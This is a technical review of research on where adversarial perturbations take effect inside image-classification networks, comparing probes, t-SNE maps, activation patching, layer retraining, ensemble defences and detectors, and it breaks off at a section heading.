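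The clean and attacked points already had substantially different distributions after the first of the network's four blocks, and they hardly overlapped after the fourth. Two other mapping methods and a second dataset gave consistent results. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions were much closer, and even their dense regions largely coincided.

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that an attack on an ordinary network produces combinations of filter responses that don't occur in clean photographs, rather than turning the features of one class into those of another. These combinations apparently arise even in the background. They link this early difference to their retraining experiments, which placed the weakness in the early layers.

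Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, also used t-SNE, but each point on their maps stands for a whole image. They tested a Wide ResNet with 28 convolutional layers and DENSER, a ten-layer design found by an evolutionary search, both trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked both networks with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

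For each clean image, they measured the distance on the map to the nearest clean image of a different class. If the attacked copy lay closer to the clean image than that, they counted the two as an overlapping pair. A layer's score is the share of pairs that overlap, so a score of 1 means no attacked image has moved as far as the nearest image of another class.

The first layers of both networks scored close to 1. At 8/255, the Wide ResNet's score dropped almost to zero after the first block of its last group and stayed there. DENSER's score fell sharply at the fourth convolutional layer, recovered almost to 1, and then dropped to zero by the tenth. The recovery may mean that a later layer suppressed much of the earlier change. But t-SNE builds a new map for every layer, so some of the dip at the fourth layer could come from the mapping.

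Valentim and colleagues say the differences emerge "early on", in the layers that extract features, by which they mean anywhere before the final classifying layers. Their numbers are closer to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's than to Siddiqui and Breuel's account of the first block. They also cite Cianfarani and colleagues, who found that clean and attacked activations are usually similar in early layers and have almost no similarity at the end of an undefended network. One reason for caution is that Valentim and colleagues used a single trained network of each design and could not reproduce the Wide ResNet's results with a retrained copy.

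The two t-SNE studies can differ about early layers because one compares single positions and the other compares whole images. Suppose an attack adds faint stripes to a photograph of a panda against a plain sky. The edge filters now respond differently at each position in the sky, so the cloud of points for single positions shifts. The photograph as a whole is still much more like its clean version than like a photograph of a ship, so it would count as overlapping in a comparison of whole images, however consistent the change in the sky was.

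### Heatmaps that shift in the middle of VGG-16

Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, used Grad-CAM to look for vulnerable layers in VGG-16. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a chosen layer to make a heatmap of the image regions that matter most to the network's output. They drew five images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found adversarial perturbations for 48% of the images. For every convolutional layer, they measured how similar the attacked image's heatmap was to the clean image's. As a control, they repeated the comparison with random noise of the same average and spread.

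The attacks changed the heatmaps more than the noise did, and the changes were generally larger in deeper layers. The first convolutional layers of the fourth and fifth blocks stood out. These are the eighth and eleventh of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers, so this study locates the problem in the middle and later parts of the network.

Renkhoff and colleagues also count a layer as "compromised" if its heatmap changes by more than the median change under noise, and report that attacks can succeed while compromising few layers or none. But half of the noisy images exceed that median by definition, so noise alone would compromise a layer about half the time. For attacked images, the rate ranged from roughly 40% to 80%, depending on how far the researchers scaled the perturbation up or down, and the low end of that range is no worse than noise.

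It is also hard to tell from these heatmaps where the evidence turns, because the gradient at the eighth layer depends on every layer after it. If the attack changes only the twelfth layer's activations, the heatmap for the eighth can still shift. The comparison with noise shows that attacks redirect the network's sensitivity, but it doesn't show which layer first held evidence for the wrong class.

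### How a probe can be right when the network is wrong

A small example shows how a probe can remain correct even when activations change at an early layer. Suppose a layer has two features, with values (1, 0) for clean images of class A and (0, 0.1) for clean images of class B. A probe uses only the first feature and predicts A if it is above 0.5. The network's next layer subtracts three times the second feature from the first, and the network outputs A if the result is positive. Both the probe and the network classify clean images correctly.

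An attack changes an image of class A from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.5). The probe still predicts A, since 0.9 is well above 0.5. The next layer computes 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6, and the network outputs B.

The table adds two other attacks on the same image.

| Image | Features | Probe's prediction | Next layer's result | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class A | (1, 0) | A | 1.0 | A |
| Clean, class B | (0, 0.1) | B | −0.3 | B |
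| Attack on the network's output | (0.9, 0.5) | A | −0.6 | B |
| Attack on the probe | (0.4, 0) | B | 0.4 | A |
| Attack on both | (0.4, 0.2) | B | −0.2 | B |

In the attack on the output, the second feature reaches 0.5, five times its value in any clean image, so a comparison of feature distributions would detect the attack at this layer. The probe does not detect it, because the first feature separates the clean classes by a wide margin and the probe gives the second no weight. The features resemble those of neither class, as Siddiqui and Breuel found.

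The layer at which the evidence turns is ambiguous. The second feature rose to 0.5 in an earlier layer, and the next layer's weight of −3 turned that rise into evidence for the wrong class. Researchers can't tell from a probe or a t-SNE map which of the two layers is responsible. They would have to retrain one of the layers or patch its activations.

These features are invented. They show that the two groups of findings are compatible, but confirming the explanation in a real ResNet would require running both probes and distribution comparisons on the same network under the same attack.

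### When the attacker aims at an inner layer

The attacks on ResNet152 were designed to change only the final answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes themselves at five depths, from the first layer to the last, with 512 images at 8/255. Accuracy at the attacked layer dropped to zero in each case. The intermediate layers are therefore not robust in themselves. They kept the right class in the first experiment because that attack was not designed to change what their probes predicted.

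Perturbations aimed at an early, middle or late probe mainly affected predictions from that part of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe roughly three zones and call the effect adversarial layer de-correlation. Later layers can still be right when an earlier probe is wrong, because they depend on the earlier layer's activations and not on its probe. In the table, lowering the first feature to 0.4 fools the probe, but the next layer still has a positive result and the network still outputs A.

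An attacker can also try to copy all of a layer's activations. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from a source image x and a "guide" image g of something else. They searched for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖hₗ(x + δ) − hₗ(g)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacked image should still look like the source, but its activations at layer l should match the guide's as closely as possible. The formula contains no class label.

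Sabour and colleagues targeted the second-to-last layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, using 100 random pairs of images and a perturbation limit of 10/255. The network never gave the attacked image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. Attacks on several other networks produced the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. The attack was fairly specific to the network it was made on, and other networks misclassified only 54% of the images on average, usually not as the guide's class.

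Here an attack on an inner layer carries through to the output, which seems to conflict with layer de-correlation. The results differ because of how much each attack changes. Fooling a CIFAR-10 probe only requires altering ten scores. An attack that copies every activation in a layer gives the later layers the same input as the guide would, so they must produce the same output. In the two-feature example, this means changing (1, 0) all the way to (0, 0.1).

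Copying the guide's activations is harder in layers closer to the pixels. Sabour and colleagues allowed larger perturbations when they targeted lower layers. They also reconstructed images from layer activations. When the attack targeted the third convolutional layer, the reconstruction from that layer mixed the source and guide. When it targeted deeper layers, reconstructions from the lower layers still resembled the source. This is consistent with the limit on how much a small perturbation can change a single filter's output, which prevents it from erasing strong edges in the first layer.

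Activations produced this way also look natural. At CaffeNet's second-to-last layer, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among images of the predicted class in 71% of cases. Statistical tests found that the attacked activations were typical of the region around the guide. By contrast, Siddiqui and Breuel found that attacks on the label produced activations outside the clean distribution. Unusual activations therefore depend on what the attacker optimises, and an attacker can avoid them.

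### Combining the layers as a defence

If an attack on the last layer leaves the others intact, the network could take a vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a "self-ensemble" that combines the predictions of probes at many depths. A plain average would be easy to defeat, because one layer with an extreme score can outweigh the rest. They therefore designed a rule called CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid:

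1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer dominates.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives that class, so that no class wins because of one outlier.
3. For each class, take a middling score, such as the median or the third highest, and choose the class for which it is largest.

Suppose three layers give "dog" scores of 2, 3 and 0, and give "car" scores of 0, 0 and 20. The averages are 1.7 for dog and 6.7 for car, so car wins because of the last layer alone. After the first step of CrossMax, the dog scores are 0, 0 and −20, and the car scores are −2, −3 and 0. The second step changes nothing, since both classes have a highest score of 0. The medians are 0 for dog and −2 for car, so dog wins.

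In a test on ordinary networks with a probe at each layer, the self-ensemble with CrossMax kept some robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 5/255. The last layer alone and the average over all layers both lost theirs at around 3/255. De-correlation therefore gave little protection when the attacker could optimise against a simple average.

The full defence also changes the input by stacking copies of each image at four resolutions, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at 8/255. Their best version combined three self-ensembles and reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They attribute about 40 percentage points of the CIFAR-10 accuracy to the multi-resolution input, about 10 to combining the layers, and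 about 20 to combining three networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and tested it again. They found that both its randomness and its CrossMax rule caused gradient masking. They then designed adaptive attacks that accounted for both, using only existing techniques.

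| Test at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best adaptive attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These are averages over ten runs on 100 test images. Fort discovered a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. The defence keeps some robustness, but far less than AutoAttack suggested. The models behind the 72% result were not public, so Zhang and colleagues tested a somewhat weaker version.

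Two existing checks could have given a warning. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, the surface was full of spikes, which make it hard for a gradient attack to find adversarial examples. They also modified the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack. It found one only 60% of the time. An attack that misses adversarial examples known to exist is too weak to show that a defence works.

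The retest covered the whole defence, so it does not measure how many inner layers changed their prediction. However, CrossMax sets aside the two highest scores for each class, so the attacks are unlikely to have succeeded through the last layer alone. Layers that fail separately when an attacker targets one of them can still fail together when the attacker targets them all. In the last row of the two-feature table, moving the features to (0.4, 0.2) fools both the probe and the network. This change has length 0.63, only slightly more than the 0.60 of the attack that fools only the probe.

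### Detecting disagreement between layers

Disagreement between layers might be more useful for detecting an attack than for choosing the class by vote. If the middle layers of a network indicate a dog and the last one indicates a car, the system can reject the image without deciding which is right. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest this use and consider it easier than defence. At least two groups have published detectors based on the uneven effect of attacks across layers: Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, and Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*.

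Yun and colleagues assume that an attack causes large jumps between a few neighbouring layers, while the disturbance stays about the same size across the others. Their detector combines two scores and needs only clean images for training and calibration.

The "recovery" score uses small networks that learn to reconstruct the activations of intermediate layers from those of the last hidden layer. On a clean image, the reconstructions should be fairly accurate. If an attack has changed the last hidden layer much more than the layers before it, the reconstructions will no longer match the actual activations. The score depends on the average error and on how unevenly the errors are spread across layers, because under the assumption only a few layers should have large errors.

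A jump in the output layer cannot be seen in the last hidden layer, so the second score tests the output. The detector applies up to six transformations to the image, each trained to change the inner activations of clean images considerably while keeping the prediction stable. If an attacked image is close to a decision boundary, these transformations should disturb its prediction more than the change in activations would suggest.

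The detector combines the two scores by standardising each against its distribution on clean images, squaring the results and adding them. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as suspicious too, so an attacker has to change the label while keeping both scores near their typical values.

As Yun and colleagues state it, the assumption has a weakness because they measure the average squared change in a layer's activations without dividing by the size of the clean activations. The size of a jump therefore depends on how the weights are scaled, as do the stretching bounds for AlexNet.

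Yun and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under both standard and adaptive attacks. Including adaptive attacks makes the evidence stronger, but how much stronger depends on how well those attacks were designed. Copying a natural image's activations, as Sabour and colleagues did, would be a demanding test because the layers after the copied one would be consistent with each other and with the output. The mismatch would instead be between the copied layer and those before it. To hide that too, the attacker would have to copy an even earlier layer, where Sabour and colleagues needed larger perturbations.

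## Which layers cause the error?

Researchers also intervene in the network to find which layer causes an error, because probes and comparisons of activations can't show this. Some use activation patching, while others retrain part of the network and check whether the whole network becomes harder to fool.

An attack can visibly change the activations in one layer, while a repair works in another and better training helps in a third. For example, suppose an image has only two values, x for a bold outline and y for a faint detail. Images of class A have x = 1 and y = 0.1, and images of class B have x = −1 and y = −0.1. The network's first layer passes x on unchanged and multiplies y by 10. Its second layer adds the results, and the network predicts A if the sum is positive. For a clean image of class A, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. An attacker who can change each value by 0.2 lowers x to 0.8 and y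 to −0.1. The sum becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the network predicts B.

The change is most visible in the first layer's output, where the response to the detail goes from 1 to −1. Restoring that response corrects the label, since the sum becomes 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. But training could prevent the error by changing the weight in either layer. The attacked sum would be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if the first layer multiplied y by 1 instead of 10, or if the first layer stayed the same and the second multiplied the response to the detail by 0.1 before adding it. Neither layer is the sole cause, because the weakness comes from the product of the two weights.

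### Restoring one filter at a time

Experiments with activation patching usually report a patch effect. Let m be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the attacker's class, where a logit is the score a network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. Then

patch effect = (m_patched − m_attacked) / (m_clean − m_attacked)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it restored the whole difference. For example, m might be +10 on the clean image, −10 on the attacked image and −6 after the experimenter restores one filter. The patch effect is then (−6 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.2, but m is still negative, so the label is still wrong. In this case, the effect would have to exceed 0.5 for the correct class to overtake the attacker's.

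In a 2024 student project, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu applied this method to GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). They used PGD to push 256 ImageNet photographs towards randomly chosen wrong classes. They then restored each convolutional filter's activation map in a separate run.

The attack took ten steps of 0.001, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than 0.01, about a third of the standard limit of 8/255. This still reduced accuracy from 74.2% to zero, but an attack at the standard limit might affect the layers differently.

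For each photograph, one filter had a much larger effect than the others. In one example, the average effect across all filters was 0.002, while the largest was 0.208. This filter was rarely the same from one photograph to the next, and it also depended on the target class.

| Images attacked | Different filters with the largest effect | Largest effect, average above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 256 photographs, random targets | 184 | 0.200 |
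| One photograph, 256 targets | 54 | 0.317 |
| 256 photographs, one target | 87 | 0.179 |

With random targets, 254 of the 256 peaks were in layer 32 or later of the 57 convolutional layers, and 161 were in the last 15 layers. Rathi and Yu conclude that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers and that PGD exploits the later ones.

They also looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected filters that affect the output together. Their search method, ACDC, works through the network and discards filters whose individual patch effect is below a threshold, here 0.1. Most circuits had two or three filters, the largest had 11, and almost all the filters were in the last 20 layers. Restoring a circuit had an average effect of 0.261.

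### Does patching restore the label?

Rathi and Yu claim in their abstract that patching single filters or circuits can recover the original prediction. In their example, GoogLeNet labels a photograph "wooden spoon" with 99.98% confidence and the attacked version "ox" with 99.94% confidence. Patching a circuit restores the "wooden spoon" label with 99.83% confidence.

This example can't be typical. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If spoon and ox together held nearly all the probability in each run, m was about 8.5 on the clean image, −7.4 on the attacked one and 6.4 after the patch. That gives a patch effect of 0.87, more than three times the average of 0.26 for a circuit. An average effect restores the label only when the attack has barely succeeded, for instance when m falls from 10 to −3. Rathi and Yu do not report how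 often patching restored the label.

They do give a figure for a related experiment, in which they altered the attacked image itself until the most important filter responded much as it had to the clean image. GoogLeNet then classified 21.9% of the images correctly, up from zero. It kept the attacker's label for 7.0%, so about 70% of the images received a label that was neither the clean prediction nor the attacker's. Random changes of the same size might also have disrupted the perturbation, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the improvement came from matching the filter's response.

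Rathi and Yu's conclusion that the adversarial effect is localised to a single filter or a small circuit is also too strong. If restoring the most important filter recovers about a fifth of the lost difference, most of the effect depends on something else.

### Why late peaks don't locate the fault

In a feed-forward network, signals travel only from the pixels towards the output. A complete cut is a set of activations that every path from the pixels to the output passes through. In a simple chain of layers, each layer is a complete cut. In GoogLeNet, a complete cut has to include all the parallel branches, and in a ResNet it has to include the connections that skip layers.

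Restoring every activation in a complete cut restores the clean output exactly, because the later layers receive the same input as in the clean run. The patch effect is therefore 1 wherever the cut is made, even at the pixels, where restoring the activations just means replacing the attacked image with the clean one. So a successful repair at a layer doesn't show that the error began there.

Single-filter effects differ between layers, but this may only reflect how many filters share the change. GoogLeNet's first layer has 64 filters. If an attack lowers m by 20 and these filters contribute equally, restoring one raises m by about 0.3, a patch effect of 0.016. If only five filters near the output carry the same change, again equally, restoring one has an effect of 0.2. Only the later layer then shows a visible peak, although the whole attack passes through both.

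ACDC makes this problem worse. With a threshold of 0.1, it would discard all 64 first-layer filters in this example, even though restoring them together would correct the label. Small circuits therefore turn up near the output partly because of the search method.

Changes to different filters can also be redundant. If either of two changes is enough to fool the network, the label returns only when both filters are restored. A better comparison would restore growing groups of filters at each depth, for example 5%, 10% and 20% of a layer, and measure how quickly the label returns as the groups grow. That would show whether the changes in early layers are harmless or spread across many filters.

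### Three channels can be enough

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, patched in the opposite direction. They ran a network on a clean image and replaced some channels of the first convolutional layer with the same channels from an attacked image. They call this method Adversarial Intervention. They tested only images that the network classified correctly before the swap.

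The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-20 with 16 channels in its first layer. The attack, with a budget of 8/255, was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Swapping in a single channel from the attacked image lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Swapping in three lowered it by up to 98 points, although most of the 560 possible combinations of three did little harm. On Imagenette, where the first layer of an EfficientNetV2 had 32 channels, some combinations of four lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. A small network that told handwritten 3s from 7s was less fragile, with serious errors beginning only when almost half of its channels came from the attacked image.

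These results need not contradict Rathi and Yu's, because the two experiments test different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of neural networks, distinguishes components that are necessary for a behaviour from those that are sufficient for it. Restoring a filter in an attacked run tests whether the change in that filter is necessary for the error, while inserting the change into a clean run tests whether it is sufficient.

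A change can be sufficient to cause an error without being necessary. Suppose m is +10 on the clean image and an attack changes five groups of early channels, each of which lowers m by 12. The attacked value is −50. Restoring one group raises it to −38, a patch effect of 0.2, and the label stays wrong. But inserting one attacked group into the clean run lowers m to −2, which is enough to make the label wrong. An experimenter who only restored activations would underestimate the early layer's effect, because the attack changes m by much more than is needed to change the label.

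Two other attacks on the same ResNet-20 fit this explanation. The Carlini & Wagner attack and HopSkipJump both search for a perturbation just large enough to change the label. Coppola and Lee had to swap almost all the channels to cause comparable damage with these attacks. They conclude that different attacks affect the network's inner representations in different ways. A simpler explanation is that a perturbation that barely succeeds no longer works when part of it is missing, whereas Auto-PGD uses the full perturbation budget and overshoots. The channel combinations that changed the logits most were largely the same for all three attacks.

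The most harmful channels also tended to have filters with larger weights. That fits with larger weights raising the limit on how strongly a single filter can respond. But ResNets normally rescale each channel after the convolution, so the size of the weights alone doesn't determine how strongly a channel affects the next layer.

Mixing three attacked channels with 13 clean ones creates a combination that may not occur with any real image, so the mismatch itself could cause some of the damage. Coppola and Lee's comparison of all combinations partly controls for this, since most mixtures were harmless.

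### How far causal methods have come

Barez and colleagues recommend testing any proposed set of components for necessity, sufficiency and specificity (whether an intervention also affects other behaviours). They also recommend comparisons with random sets of the same size and repeated runs with different random seeds. Coppola and Lee's exhaustive comparison partly meets these recommendations. Neither they nor Rathi and Yu tested specificity, for example by checking whether a filter that matters under attack matters just as much for ordinary photographs.

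Barez and colleagues note that the patch effect, which is a ratio, can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable if the clean and corrupted runs give almost the same result. The instability matters less when an attack produces a confident error, because the denominator is then large. The ratio can still fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because patching a filter might lower the score of the attacker's class further than the clean run did, or disturb the balance between other filters and make the error worse.

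Even a circuit that passes these tests may not be unique. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched for circuits in vision transformers by patching the connections between components instead of the components themselves. They created corrupted images by removing the object and filling in the background. A standard ImageNet transformer could recognise a chosen class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of its connections.

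When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different images, the circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either, so two circuits of 100 connections that share 75 score 0.6 (75/125). The researchers think the differences reflect real redundancy in the network and suggest treating the result as a distribution over plausible circuits.

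They also used circuits to repair errors caused by words added to an image, such as a label stuck over a photograph. They identified the connections that carried the effect of the added text, then suppressed the corresponding pattern in the activations. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening in the early layers alone reduced the success rate, but using random circuits of the same size did not.

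This is stronger causal evidence than Rathi and Yu's because it includes a control and the repair's success rate. But visible text is a very different attack from a perturbation at 8/255, and transformers process images differently from CNNs. The results show that targeted repairs inside a vision model are possible, but not which layers cause small-perturbation errors in CNNs.

### Retraining blocks of layers

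Siddiqui and Breuel argue, mainly from retraining experiments, that the early layers cause the error. They divided two VGG networks and two ResNets into six modules each. They first trained a whole network, either naturally or adversarially. They then gave some modules new random weights and retrained those modules the other way, while keeping the rest frozen. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, adversarial training used seven steps of PGD at 8/255. All tests used 200 steps.

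On CIFAR-10, adversarial retraining made a naturally trained network robust if it included the early modules, but not if it was limited to the late ones. Conversely, naturally retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network removed its robustness and hardly changed its clean accuracy. In a finer test on ResNet-18, the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers. The first layer contributed the most, but the gains built up over several layers.

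Siddiqui and Breuel tried every combination of modules in ResNet-18, because a single split between early and late modules could miss a useful combination, such as the first module and the last. Median robust accuracy was lower whenever the first modules lacked adversarial training, and no particular pairing of early and late modules made up for this.

Later modules mattered more on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the middle modules were also important. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that objects in larger images cover more pixels, so the network needs larger receptive fields to recognise them. They also point out that most of a network's weights are in its later modules. The ImageNet experiment covered only ResNet-50, with a budget of 4/255 and a faster form of adversarial training that takes a single gradient step, so it differed from the other experiments in more than the dataset.

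Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining only the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. That is a fair summary of the CIFAR-10 results if "early" covers several layers, but the ImageNet results don't support it.

### How much robustness each part provides

Bakiskan and colleagues used a similar method on CIFAR-10 but moved the cut one layer at a time. They tested the networks with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, and their tables allow a direct comparison between early and late training. The fully adversarially trained ResNet had a robust accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 0% for the naturally trained one.

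The experiments in the table start from the naturally trained ResNet, whose layers form four groups (the first convolutional layer counts as part of the first group). In each experiment, the researchers split the network between two groups, froze the layers on one side, and retrained the layers on the other side adversarially from scratch.

| Position of the cut | Later layers retrained | Earlier layers retrained |
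|---|---|---|
| After the first convolutional layer | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| After the first group | 43.1% | 13.6% |
| After the second group | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| After the third group | No better than guessing (10%) | 45.8% |

Keeping the natural first layer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and keeping the natural last group and final classifier lowered it by less than three. Most of the difference came from the second and third groups, so the results for this ResNet do not support the idea that robustness depends mainly on the first filters. The 13.6% in the second row means little, because that network classified only 17.0% of clean images correctly.

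VGG depended more on its early layers. When the first four of its 13 convolutional layers were naturally trained and frozen, adversarially retraining the rest failed completely. Retraining only the first seven gave 39.3%, close to the 42.5% of the fully adversarially trained VGG.

These accuracies are useful for comparing layers but do not indicate the best robustness available today. The networks are small, and other researchers have improved adversarial training by adding generated training images.

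### When a lower loss does not change the label

Bakiskan and colleagues also began with the adversarially trained ResNet, froze its early layers and retrained the rest on clean images. When they froze the first group of layers, about a quarter of the network, the average loss under attack fell from 38.1 to 19.8, but robust accuracy rose only from zero to 1.4%.

They argue that loss is the better measure when accuracy is close to zero. A network that gives the wrong class a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both make an error, but the second is much further from the right answer. Loss is therefore a reasonable way to detect small contributions. However, a loss of 19.8 corresponds to a probability of about three in a billion for the correct class. The robust early layers made the network's errors less extreme but did not make it usefully robust.

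The loss fell roughly exponentially as the number of adversarially trained layers grew, which Bakiskan and colleagues interpret as evidence that the first few layers play a major role. Their figures can also be interpreted differently. The table shows how much higher the loss remained than in a control network, where the researchers adversarially retrained the later layers instead.

| Adversarially trained part | Loss under attack | Excess over the control |
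|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| First group | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| First two groups | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| First three groups | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Everything except the final classifier | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Each of the first three groups cut the remaining excess loss by about half. The first group produced the largest fall only because there was more loss to remove. The fourth group removed the largest proportion of the loss that remained.

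Retraining one layer at a time gives better evidence that early layers matter. When Bakiskan and colleagues naturally retrained only the first convolutional layer of the adversarially trained ResNet, robust accuracy fell to 14.1%. It was 39.2% when they retrained only the last convolutional layer this way, and 45.1% when they retrained only the final classifier. In VGG, naturally retraining the second convolutional layer reduced robust accuracy to 2.1%.

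But these results also depend on whether the later layers can adapt to the first. A ResNet with a naturally trained first layer and adversarially trained later layers reached 47.6% when the later layers were trained second and could adapt. With the same split, but with the later layers trained first and then frozen, retraining the first layer naturally left about 14%. The large drop shows that retraining a layer naturally can reintroduce fragile features into a robust network, not that a naturally trained first layer makes robustness impossible.

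### Resetting a layer to random weights

Retraining changes a layer in a particular direction, but Siddiqui and Breuel also tried resetting one layer at a time to random weights, without retraining. In a naturally trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, resetting an early layer tended to make the network considerably more robust, and resetting a layer never made it significantly more vulnerable. On ImageNet, resetting early layers also tended to increase robustness, but it damaged the network so much that the results were hard to interpret.

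Resetting the first layers affected the adversarially trained ResNet-50 much more than the naturally trained one. Siddiqui and Breuel take this as evidence that adversarial training changes those layers substantially. The result also fits Chowers and Weiss's finding that naturally trained networks can do almost as well with a random first layer, provided the rest of the network is trained with that layer in place.

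Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the weakness comes from training. Training may make it worse but can't be the whole explanation, because *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that networks with random weights can have adversarial examples very close to the original image. A reset layer might help simply by scrambling the faint patterns that later layers had learned to use. That would weaken the attack's influence on the output but also remove information that the network needs for clean images.

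### When later layers cannot compensate

In the two-value example, retraining the second layer could fix the error because the first layer kept the outline and the detail separate. Retraining the second layer could not fix it if the first layer passed on only their weighted sum, x + 10y. An attacked image of class A could then produce −0.2 and an attacked image of class B could produce +0.2, so no rule based on the sum could classify every attacked image correctly.

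Something like this may explain why later layers in Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet could compensate for one naturally trained group but not for three. They attribute the failure to the growth of the perturbation in the naturally trained layers, but that explanation doesn't distinguish lost information from information that is merely hard to use.

Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, address this problem with a measure that doesn't depend on how the later layers were trained. They build on earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues, which treats the first layers of a network as a feature extractor f. For two images x₁ and x₂ from different classes, the measure is the smallest ε that allows

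f(x₁ + δ₁) = f(x₂ + δ₂)

where neither δ₁ nor δ₂ is larger than ε. If an attacker can make a panda and an ostrich produce identical features within the budget, no later classifier can label both correctly. Calculating these distances for many pairs gives a limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier that uses those features. Comparing the limits at successive layers shows where the network loses the ability to be robust.

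The sum x + 10y is 2 for clean images of one class and −2 for the other, a gap of 4. A perturbation of size ε can move each sum by 11ε, so the sums can meet when 22ε = 4, or ε ≈ 0.18, which is within the attacker's limit of 0.2. In the original pixels, the outlines would not meet until ε = 1.

However, this measure gives a perfect score to any injective layer, meaning one that always produces different outputs for different inputs. The original first layer, which passes on x and 10y separately, is injective. Two attacked images can have the same features only if they have the same pixels, so the distance remains 1. Multiplying the detail by 10 made the network fragile, but this does not affect the score because a later layer could divide by 10.

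Early convolutional layers often output more values than they take in. For example, six 5 × 5 filters turn the 3,072 values of a small colour image into 4,704 responses. Wang and Cullina explain that the original measure therefore assigns all the weakness to layers that reduce the number of dimensions and gives no information about most other layers.

Their solution is to follow the layer with a random linear projection, which combines its outputs into fewer weighted sums. The projection loses some information, so a feature that the attacker can move a long way interferes with the others. If the random weights in the two-value example are both 1, the projected feature is x + 10y, and the distance falls from 1 to 0.18. For a first layer that multiplies y by 1, the same projection gives x + y. The gap is then 2.2, each sum can move by 2ε, and the distance is 0.55. The projected measure can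 therefore distinguish the two layers, although both are injective.

Wang and Cullina report that the projection gives useful information about how well a layer's features would support a robust classifier. It is a better test of the features themselves than retraining, where the result also depends on the size of the remaining network and how well it trains. However, the network's real later layers can learn to ignore a fragile feature, as the second layer in the example could, or give it more weight than a random projection would. A low score therefore shows that a layer's features are easy to disturb, but the effect on the label depends on how the later layers use them.

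## What do pictures of a fooled network show?

Patching and retraining can show which layers an attack depends on, but not what the affected filters detect. If restoring one filter raises the score for "panda", that filter might respond to ears, to fur or to something with no simple name. Several research groups have used activation maps to try to find out, and some have traced a wrong label to a feature that a person can name, such as a missing ear.

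### Comparing two sets of maps

The basic procedure is much the same in all of these studies:

1. Run the network on the clean image and on the attacked image, and save the activation maps of the same channels both times.
2. Subtract one map from the other for every channel.
3. Display the clean map, the attacked map and the difference, using one brightness scale for the whole layer.
4. Pick the channels with the largest differences, work out what they detect, and look in earlier layers for the channels that feed them.

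The common scale matters because image software often sets the brightness of each picture according to that picture's own range of values. Suppose an attack lowers one channel's peak from 2.0 to 1.5 and raises another's from 0.02 to 0.06. With separate scales, the two differences look equally bright, although the first is more than ten times as large.

A layer may have hundreds of channels, so tools usually reduce each channel's map to a single number, such as its largest value. This can hide a change in where the channel responds most strongly. If a channel peaks at 1.5 on a cat's face in the clean image and at 1.5 on its feet in the attacked one, the maximum is the same, but the full difference map shows a large drop at the face and a large rise at the feet.

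A strong response may also have little to do with the label. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a photograph that ResNet-101, a deep ImageNet classifier, labels "Shetland sheepdog". The most active map they found belonged to a channel that detects balls, and the second most active to a channel that detects dogs' heads. Choosing channels by activity alone would therefore make the ball the main part of the explanation.

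### Finding the channels that matter

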